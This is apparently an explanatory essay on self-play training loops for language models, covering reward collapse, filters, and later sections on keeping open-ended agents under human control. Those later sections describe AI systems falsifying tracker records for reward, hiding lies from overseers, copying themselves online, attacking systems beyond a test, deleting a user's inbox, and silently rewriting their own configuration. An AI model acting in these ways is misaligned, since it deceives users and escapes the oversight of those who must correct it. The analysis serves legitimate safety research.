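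Neither reward measures learning. For example, the proposer could write a program that scrambles a number thoroughly and reports whether the result is odd or even. The program would pass the check because it always gives the same output for the same input, and a solver that could only guess would be right half the time. The proposer could keep earning a reward of 0.5 for such programs, much as a curious agent keeps watching a noisy television. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* similarly objects that the *R-Zero* reward captures only how confused the solver is.

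### How much comes from outside?

Training a coding model with 7 billion parameters this way raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best other model in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which had trained on problems people selected, scored 1.8 points lower. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

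Little of this gain came from learning to set better problems. With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Zhao and colleagues got about four-fifths of that increase by training only the solver, which raised the average to 45.4.

"Zero data" here means that no person wrote the training problems. The base model had already learned Python and mathematics from human text, and people chose the interpreter, the three kinds of problem and the rules for accepting a problem. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching, and uses an outside search environment instead of the interpreter.

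The base model also limits the range of questions the proposer generates. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 questions each without examples. They scored each set by estimating how many distinct kinds of question it contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12. Prompting with a whole collection of existing questions, a modest amount of human material, raised the score to 29.

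### When the model marks its own answers

Suppose a solver answers a question ten times. Seven answers contain the same mistake, two are correct and one is wrong in a different way. Under a majority reward, the seven earn 1 and the rest earn 0. After the usual adjustment for the group's average and spread, each of the seven has an advantage of +0.65, and each of the others, including the correct ones, has −1.53. Training therefore makes the mistake more common. If each update doubled its odds, the shares would change like this:

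| Updates | Shared mistake | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% |
| 1 | 82% | 12% |
| 2 | 90% | 6% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |

A softer version sets each answer's reward to the share of the group that agrees with it. The mistake gets 0.7 and the correct answer 0.2, so training still reinforces the mistake. A reward for confidence, such as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its answer, is also higher for the mistake (−0.36) than for the correct answer (−1.61). Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, cite an analysis by He and colleagues that found that such rewards work when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fail when it doesn't.

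These rewards can still raise test scores. Suppose a solver's most common answer is correct on 60 of 100 questions. It gets those 60 right 70% of the time and the other 40 right 20% of the time, so its average score is 50%. Training it towards its most common answers could raise this to 60%, because it would always get the 60 right and the other 40 wrong. It would then have nothing more to gain from this training, because all its answers to each question would agree. A real model could do better, since skills learned on some questions might help with others, but the example shows how an early gain can come from giving already common answers more often.

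An outside check can catch the shared mistake, though it has drawbacks. *JURY-RL* (2026) selects an answer by vote and requires a formal proof to confirm it. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model received no reward after a failed proof, its average score was 30.6, compared with 32.6 for plain majority voting. *JURY-RL* instead shifts some reward to the minority answers when the proof fails, and reports better results than the other methods it tested that aren't given correct answers.

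Another option is to compare different models, which may not share the same mistakes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses three solvers, one of them from another model family, and rewards the proposer for questions on which they disagree. It reports a gain of 1.34 points over *R-Zero*, but its model also had an extra round of training, which may explain part of the difference.

### What makes the loop collapse?

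Pu and colleagues separated the reward from the filter that decides which problems enter training. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model predict the output of Python programs, and they used the same kind of filter as *Absolute Zero*. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

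They repeated the experiment in a tiny language of 15 operations, where every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The last two columns give accuracy after training. Before training, it was about 14% on Python and 53% on the tiny language.

| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 71% | 61% |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
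| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, the filter kept training stable under every reward tested, and training collapsed under all of them without it. Solvers rewarded for agreement gave unanimous wrong answers, and within about 200 steps the gap between their agreement score and their true accuracy was near its maximum. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on hidden randomness or side effects, so there was no stable answer to learn.

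Rewarding agreement helped even a model that started at 14%, probably because wrong predictions about a well-defined program tend to differ from one another. If 2 of 16 answers are right and the other 14 are all different, each right answer gets a reward of 2/16 and each wrong one gets 1/16. Agreement is a much worse guide to correctness when many people, and therefore many models, make the same mistake.

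The results in the tiny language give weaker support. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for the truth stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing. Pu and colleagues explain that the language has no ambiguous programs for the filter to remove. That test had only 150 problems, so 58% isn't reliably different from 60%.

They also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner on Python if its proposer was judged against the true answers. They attribute this to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge fastest. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. In the tiny language, the same pairing also ended with higher accuracy than its counterpart, 38% against 18%. The paradox shows that giving the proposer the true answers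 isn't a safeguard, but it is less well established than the effect of the filter.

Small leaks in the filter can be hard to notice. Using no ground truth in either reward, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but 0.4% with a 40% leak. In another run, they introduced the 5% leak after 150 clean steps, and accuracy at step 500 was 48.1% instead of 68.6%. It is unclear why the late leak did so much more damage than one present from the start, though variation between runs may be part of the reason.

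A sound filter doesn't always prevent collapse either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming problems with an outside grader. In one diagnostic run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The model wasn't writing its own problems or marking its own answers, so collapse doesn't require either. Lin attributes the fall to continued training that narrowed the model around brittle patterns. A different training method improved results over a series of short runs, but success still fell by about 17 points from each run's peak to its end.

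### The same problem in different words

*R-Zero* penalises similar wording only within a batch, so its proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording an old problem or repeating one from an earlier round. For example, "Ten chickens and rabbits have 28 legs between them; how many are rabbits?" and "Ten motorcycles and cars have 28 wheels between them; how many are cars?" are worded differently, but the same calculation answers both.

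In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that the share of new questions GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84% as training continued. Their remedy uses a separate coding model to turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then penalises programs that resemble any from the current or earlier rounds. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. With these changes, the repeated share fell from 59% to 53%.

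The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method and model | Start | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Zero*, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| *R-Diverse*, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| *R-Zero*, 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| *R-Diverse*, 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

*R-Diverse* still treats the solver's majority answer as correct, so these gains didn't require checking answers against the truth. Its questions also became harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model got 47.5% of the first round's questions right and 39% of the fifth's. But the larger model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 17.7 to 12.2 between the third and fifth rounds, which was lower than before training.

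### Tasks without exact answers

A request to plan a project or summarise a subject has many good answers, so neither a code interpreter nor a majority vote can grade them. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model as a judge. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia article, and the judge reads the article and lists what a good answer should contain. The solver doesn't see the article and has to search for the information. The solver's main reward is the share of these criteria that its answer meets, and the proposer's reward is highest when that share averages one half.

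The table gives average scores on eight sets of open-ended tasks, which a separate model from OpenAI marked.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

These results were close to those from training on about 9,000 prompts people had selected. The proposer mattered more here than in *Absolute Zero*. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the proposer after the first round, the Qwen3 model reached only 40.5, because the tasks became too easy.

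Two safeguards were essential. The first rejects tasks that have little to do with the article or refer to things the solver couldn't identify. Without it, the proposer's tasks became more generic and the Qwen3 score fell to 37.4. The second reduces the reward for very long answers, which the judge tends to overrate. Without it, the score fell to 32.8, well below the starting point. Both versions looked much like the full method through the second round, so a two-round experiment would have missed the failures.

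### Has any loop kept improving?

*R-Diverse* has the longest unbroken series of gains, with five rounds on two models. Each round contained only 15 solver updates, for 75 in total. Lin's run peaked at about step 50 and had fully collapsed by step 200. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but 75 updates is a short test of whether improvement can last.

*SCOPE* improved in all three rounds, though by less each time on two of its three models. *R-Zero* has a weaker record. Huang and colleagues report that three rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's general reasoning score by 3.81 points. But when *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 56.8 to 65.6 in the first round, then was 66.2 and 65.8 in the next two. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, which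 is what we would expect if training were mainly sharpening existing abilities.

Yu, Mou and colleagues show a similar pattern in a related method, where a model trains repeatedly on answers it labelled itself, to questions it didn't write. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and later rounds added little or lowered it.

Learning eventually plateaus even with a strict filter. In Pu and colleagues' stable runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered training by the end. In the run where both roles used the truth, learning was fast for about 160 steps, slowed while the solver reused old problems, and stopped after about 440 steps. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside. That would probably help, but it would also give up the aim of a loop that needs no new human material.

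### Is the filter an objective under another name?

The filter is sometimes part of the reward. *Absolute Zero* deducts 1 point from the proposer when a proposal fails the check, and *SCOPE* gives such a proposal no reward for difficulty. Even where the filter only removes problems, as in Pu and colleagues' account, a designer has decided what counts as a valid problem and the model can't change that decision. The filter is therefore an external standard, and a model trained in a loop that depends on it doesn't choose its tasks entirely for itself.

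But the standard is much less specific than a reward for a particular task. One rule covers every program that Python can run repeatably, and when the solver is rewarded for agreement, the rule gives no information about which answer is right. A similar rule would help the four-room robot. If the robot practised only on actions that gave the same result twice, it would keep the buttons and nearly always reject the screen, where two images match once in 1,024 times. This simple rule would do some of what learning-progress rewards are meant to do by estimation.

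The same rule would admit every button on the million-button box. Repeatability and difficulty don't distinguish a program that teaches something useful from an equally hard but pointless one, so people still judge the result with tests they chose. Outside programming, worthless tasks may also pass the filter more easily. *SCOPE* relies on a frozen language model to recognise good tasks, and a proposer that kept improving could learn to write worthless ones that the model accepts.

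## What happens to human control when a system sets its own goals?

A model that writes worthless tasks only wastes computing time, but a capable system that sets itself harmful goals could do real damage. Such goals are hard to rule out in advance because an autotelic agent writes its goals while it runs, so the designer has no finished list to check. With a fixed task, the designer can compare the reward with what they want. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again. A designer who thought of this could change the reward before switching the robot on.

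The designer can still check the rule that produces the goals, but how much they learn from it depends on the goal space. If the four-room robot can only aim for pictures on the button box, it has at most eight goals, and the designer can check them all. If it describes its goals in ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10³⁰ possible descriptions. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still too many for anyone to read. A rule that favours goals with a changing success rate doesn't exclude any of them, since a robot can make progress at picking locks as easily as at stacking cubes.

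### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives in the algorithm, and the incentives the resulting agents acquire. The explicit incentive is nearly a direct translation of the ideal objective in ordinary training, but in open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

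Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their main example, treating it as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Humans acquired other incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, and then learned to satisfy them in ways that don't help reproduction, for example by using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, exists because people are not devoted to reproducing. A designer who insisted that agents stick to the explicit incentive might therefore prevent the best results.

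This argument is made from the agents' point of view. People are glad that they escaped evolution's incentive to reproduce, but a designer who wanted only offspring would think the project had gone wrong. An AI that outgrew its incentives might also approve of the result, whether or not its designers did.

The evidence on how far people can steer open-ended processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended system has produced. But cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to fix. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but they suggest experiments. In one, researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies ended up with similar products, designers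 could hope to predict what a search will produce.

### Safety checks that go out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, start from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and add a measure of harm, h. The risk of a future artifact A, as estimated at time t, is:

risk at t = average of h(A), given what the observer knows at t

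An artifact is acceptable if this risk is below some threshold. Because the system's artifacts keep getting harder to predict, checking today's may be little help in judging later ones.

They derive several problems from this. Harmful outcomes are hard to anticipate, guidance needs constant updating, and values may drift as the system changes. Results are hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. The search can also use a lot of resources for an uncertain return, and its products may change society faster than institutions can respond. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third.

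The formal argument is weaker than the list. A program that composes increasingly surprising melodies could meet the novelty condition without harming anyone, so unpredictability alone doesn't imply danger. The formula for a failed safety check also describes an observer who, at time t, already rates one artifact as safe and a later one as too risky. An observer who rates both as safe and is wrong about the second is more worrying. The trilemma can hold only for systems that are already well designed, since a badly designed one could improve in all three respects at once.

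Two examples involve OpenClaw, an agent that can act on a user's email and files. One agent began deleting a user's inbox after its memory filled up and the program discarded an instruction to ask before acting. It was still working on the user's task, so the case shows how an agent can lose a constraint, not how it chooses a goal. In a case closer to self-set goals, another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

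*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives more systematic evidence. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, went from 39.5% to 55.3% unsafe completions on a safety test as it modified itself. In other studies, agents that had gathered experience only on harmless tasks later became easier to attack on risky ones. The survey leaves open whether a loop without human input can stay safe from one cycle to the next.

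Sheth and colleagues want people to monitor these systems while they run, but a long search produces too much for people to read. FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to look for better algorithms, took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins. At one minute per iteration, a full-time reviewer would need about eight years to check them all. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest that automatic monitors that need little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to people or to monitors that use more compute. They also propose limits on how much artifacts may change between steps, rules that the system may never break, and overseers that keep learning alongside it.

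The paper is less clear about how much to hold back. It calls for addressing the risks "before further development", but later says it is not calling for broad constraints on development. The position in its title, which refers only to deployment, is easier to defend because researchers need some open-ended systems to study, and a sandbox limits the damage if something goes wrong.

### User feedback above, measurements below

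Silver and Sutton offer the most developed proposal for keeping such a system under human direction. They accept that an agent pursuing one fixed measurement wouldn't reliably do what its user wants, so they propose two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward built from measured signals. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts how the reward combines them.

In their example, a user tells a health assistant to "improve my fitness". A neural network turns this goal into a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant might consider recommending a gym or a health podcast. It would use a world model to predict how each would affect those measurements, then choose the better one. If the user later reports being unhappy, the network changes the reward.

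The structure is similar to Singh and colleagues' optimal reward framework, with user satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness. Silver and Sutton call the lower-level reward intrinsic because the system constructs it to serve the user's feedback. The user still supplies the overall goal, while the system chooses what to measure and how to improve it.

Silver and Sutton don't give a formula, but a simple one shows how the correction could work. Suppose the reward is the number of steps, in thousands, plus the hours of sleep multiplied by a weight, and the assistant is considering three plans.

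| Plan | Recorded steps | Recorded sleep | Reward with sleep weight 1 | Reward with sleep weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise and early nights | 10,000 | 7.5 hours | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Late runs that cut into sleep | 16,000 | 5 hours | 21 | 31 |
| Falsify the tracker's records | 30,000 | 9 hours | 39 | 57 |

If the assistant considers only the honest plans, it starts by recommending late runs. The user complains of being tired, the weight on sleep rises to 3, and the assistant switches to moderate exercise. Silver and Sutton have this kind of gradual correction in mind. They argue that it could also stop a paper-clip maker, because signs of human concern would change the reward before the factories covered the Earth.

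The plan to falsify the records, however, scores highest on both signals, so it ranks first whatever positive weights the user's feedback produces. In *Reward Function Design*, Steve Byrnes (2025) makes the more general objection that adjusting a reward helps only if at least one of the available settings leads to good behaviour. He thinks nobody has yet found a suitable set of rewards to search.

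Silver and Sutton could add signals that the assistant can't alter, such as a fitness test at a clinic, or let the network learn from complaints about falsified records. They acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't reason in human terms may be harder to understand. They also say that real experiments take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

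### What a penalty for lying teaches

A complaint about false records arrives only if somebody discovers them. As Byrnes points out, a penalty for lying therefore looks the same to the learning algorithm as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose falsifying the records gains the assistant 1 point and discovery costs it 10. On average it earns:

1 − 10 × (chance of discovery)

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each lie and loses 10 if the user discovers it. If the user discovers one lie in five, the average reward for a lie is −1, and training discourages lying. But some lies are harder to discover. A lie with a 5% chance of discovery earns 0.5 on average, so training encourages it. Raising the penalty to 30 makes the average reward for that lie negative, but a lie with a 1% chance of discovery still earns 0.7. A larger penalty reduces the number of lies that increase the agent's reward and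 gives the agent more reason to find the ones that remain.

Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. He argues that they will eventually produce agents that seem cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave unseen. His prediction is about future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. The arithmetic shows why undetected lying can increase an agent's reward, but not how far the habit would spread. An agent that lies about step counts might never lie about anything more important.

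Byrnes thinks people avoid this problem because some human rewards depend on thoughts. Most people wouldn't press a button that harmed distant aliens in exchange for a small treat, even if no one would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people when they are physically present and stops adjusting this recogniser when they are absent, so getting away with harming an absent friend doesn't teach a person to stop caring.

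Curiosity is also non-behaviorist in this sense, because it depends on the agent's predictions, but it gives the agent no particular reason to be kind. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to write a reward that would give it one.

An agent can be dangerous without an intrinsic reward or a self-chosen goal. Suppose a developer tests how well an agent can break into computers. The agent might attack systems outside the test to find out how the developer scores it, even though it didn't choose the test or the scoring.

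### Does the agent want the reward?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner argued that an agent trained on a reward doesn't necessarily end up pursuing whatever earns it. We have assumed so far that it does. During training, a reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. The agent doesn't need any concept of the reward for this to happen, so it may develop habits or aims that earned reward in training without pursuing reward itself.

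For example, an agent that earns 1 point whenever someone presses a red button may develop the goal of getting people to press it. A wire runs from the button to the computer that records the points. The agent could earn the same points by cutting into the wall and joining the ends of the wire, but it may have no reason to, because that wouldn't get anyone to press the button.

Byrnes largely agrees that the reward and the learned motive can differ. He gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because taking it conflicts with their current values, even though it would be rewarding. Taking the drug might change those values. Similarly, an agent judges a new plan by its learned estimate of value before any reward for that plan arrives. If the plan is to copy itself onto the internet, it may be too late to correct the estimate afterwards.

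A reader objected that this protection seems fragile, because a slightly more intelligent agent might trace the wire from the button to its own reward and start to care about that instead. Byrnes replied that understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person want it, so an agent could understand the wire and still care about the button. The reply shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training would reliably produce one.

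Turner's argument implies that a harmful reward is less certain to produce a harmful agent, but also that a good reward is less certain to produce a good one. This applies to intrinsic rewards such as empowerment too. An agent trained on empowerment might come to want control in general, or it might only come to like something that went along with empowerment in training, such as rooms with many doors. Its designer couldn't tell which from the reward formula.

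### Replies to Byrnes

The obvious reply to Byrnes is that developers can watch for bad behaviour and change the reward, as they do now, and he expects this to keep working for quite a while. It would fail once an agent could plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide whatever would prompt it. Nobody knows how capable an agent would have to be to do this, or whether developers would see failed attempts first.

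One reader of *Reward Function Design* proposed searching for good rewards in simulated societies. Byrnes agreed that some settings, such as the relative strength of different drives, probably need trial and error. But he warned that an agent raised in a simulation might care about other AIs but not people.

Another suggestion was that the agent treat the reward as evidence about what is valuable rather than as the thing to maximise. An agent that knew its evidence might be wrong would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. Byrnes answered that he uses "reward function" for whatever fills a particular slot in the learning algorithm, and that how the trained agent regards it depends on the algorithm. So someone would still have to design an algorithm that produces this caution.

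A third reader proposed making agents averse to risk and paying them for their work. If w is the amount of resources the agent has, its utility would be:

utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

A larger α makes the agent more cautious. With α = 1, a guaranteed payment of 3 has a utility of 0.95. An attempt to seize unlimited resources that has a 90% chance of success, and yields nothing if it fails, has an average utility of 0.90, so the agent would take the payment. The reader's claim that reward hacking would then be impossible seems too strong, because somebody still has to decide whether the work deserves payment, and the agent could deceive that person. The agent would also choose to seize resources over taking the payment if its plan were nearly certain to succeed.

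### Deriving a robot's drives from what people ask for

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) adds human purposes to the motivations of a robot that otherwise finds its own goals. A language model discusses a request with the user until the user confirms that the model has understood it. A second model divides the purpose into weighted missions. A third writes a drive for each mission, a formula whose value should fall to zero only when the robot has completed that mission. The robot then works out for itself which goals and skills will reduce its drives.

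For example, if the user wants apples sorted by colour, the drive for putting the red apple on the right side of the table is:

drive = max(0, 0.5 − x)

Here x is the apple's position from left to right. The drive is 0.3 when x is 0.2, and zero when x is 0.5 or more. Because the drive is a short formula, a person can inspect it and find its faults. For example, this drive would also be zero if the apple rolled off the right edge of the table.

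The tests used 45 deliberately vague requests for three tasks. Talking with the user made the robot's description of the task much closer to the intended one. They needed an average of 3 rounds of conversation to agree when the user also supplied a picture, and 4.5 without one. But the drives for stacking cylinders by size were invalid in 6 of 15 cases. When a request was still ambiguous, repeated runs often produced different formulas. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest asking the user another question when the formulas differ, which seems an easy and useful safeguard.

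The user approves a description in words, but the robot acts on formulas. In the tests, an expert checked the formulas by hand, but the system is meant for people who couldn't do that. The robot is also less open-ended, because it chooses only how to serve a purpose and not which purpose to serve. It keeps its built-in needs, including novelty, so the designer must still decide how to weigh these against the user's missions.

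### Limiting where the agent may explore

A designer could let the agent choose its own goals but restrict what it may try. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance, ε, of behaviour already known to be safe. If the set of known safe behaviour never grows, the agent will eventually run out of new things to try, and the system is no longer open-ended. If each new behaviour that passes a check is added to the set, 100 steps can take the agent as far as 100ε from where it started, and its safety then depends on every one of those checks.

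Ecoffet and colleagues call the underlying problem selective discovery, which means finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. They suggest a simple test in which a search must find as many new ways for a robot to move as possible without once driving it into a wall.

Control gets harder the longer the search runs. Suppose one new behaviour in 10,000 would be catastrophic, and a filter catches 99% of those. Each behaviour the agent tries then has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% after 10,000 behaviours and 63% after a million. An endless search can keep its total risk low only if the risk per behaviour keeps falling. For example, if each batch of 1,000 behaviours carried half the risk of the previous batch, the total could never exceed twice the risk of the first batch. To keep the risk per behaviour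 falling, the filter has to improve faster than the search becomes more dangerous.

Limits can also rule out useful discoveries. Novelty search solved the hard maze by keeping odd behaviour that later proved useful. A cautious filter might reject such behaviour because nothing similar has been tested.

### A system with no goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing self-chosen goals altogether. Their system, Scientist AI, would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly, so the system wouldn't commit to one theory when several fit the data.

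In the four-room building, a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that a particular switch turns off the lights, but it wouldn't press the switch. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that chance were too high.

This approach gives up more than the others. A Scientist AI can't explore, so it learns only from data that people or other systems collect. It might identify the most informative experiment, but someone else would have to run it. It also remains non-agentic only if people use it that way. A developer could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and have a program carry out each answer. The combination would be an agent, even though the part that answers the questions has no goals of its own.

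The guardrail is easier to combine with open-ended learning, because the agent could still choose its own goals and the Scientist AI would only veto actions. But the Scientist AI's estimates would be least certain for actions unlike anything in its data, and an open-ended agent would keep proposing such actions. If the guardrail blocked every action it was unsure about, the agent would explore very little, and if it allowed them, it would offer little protection when the agent tried something new.
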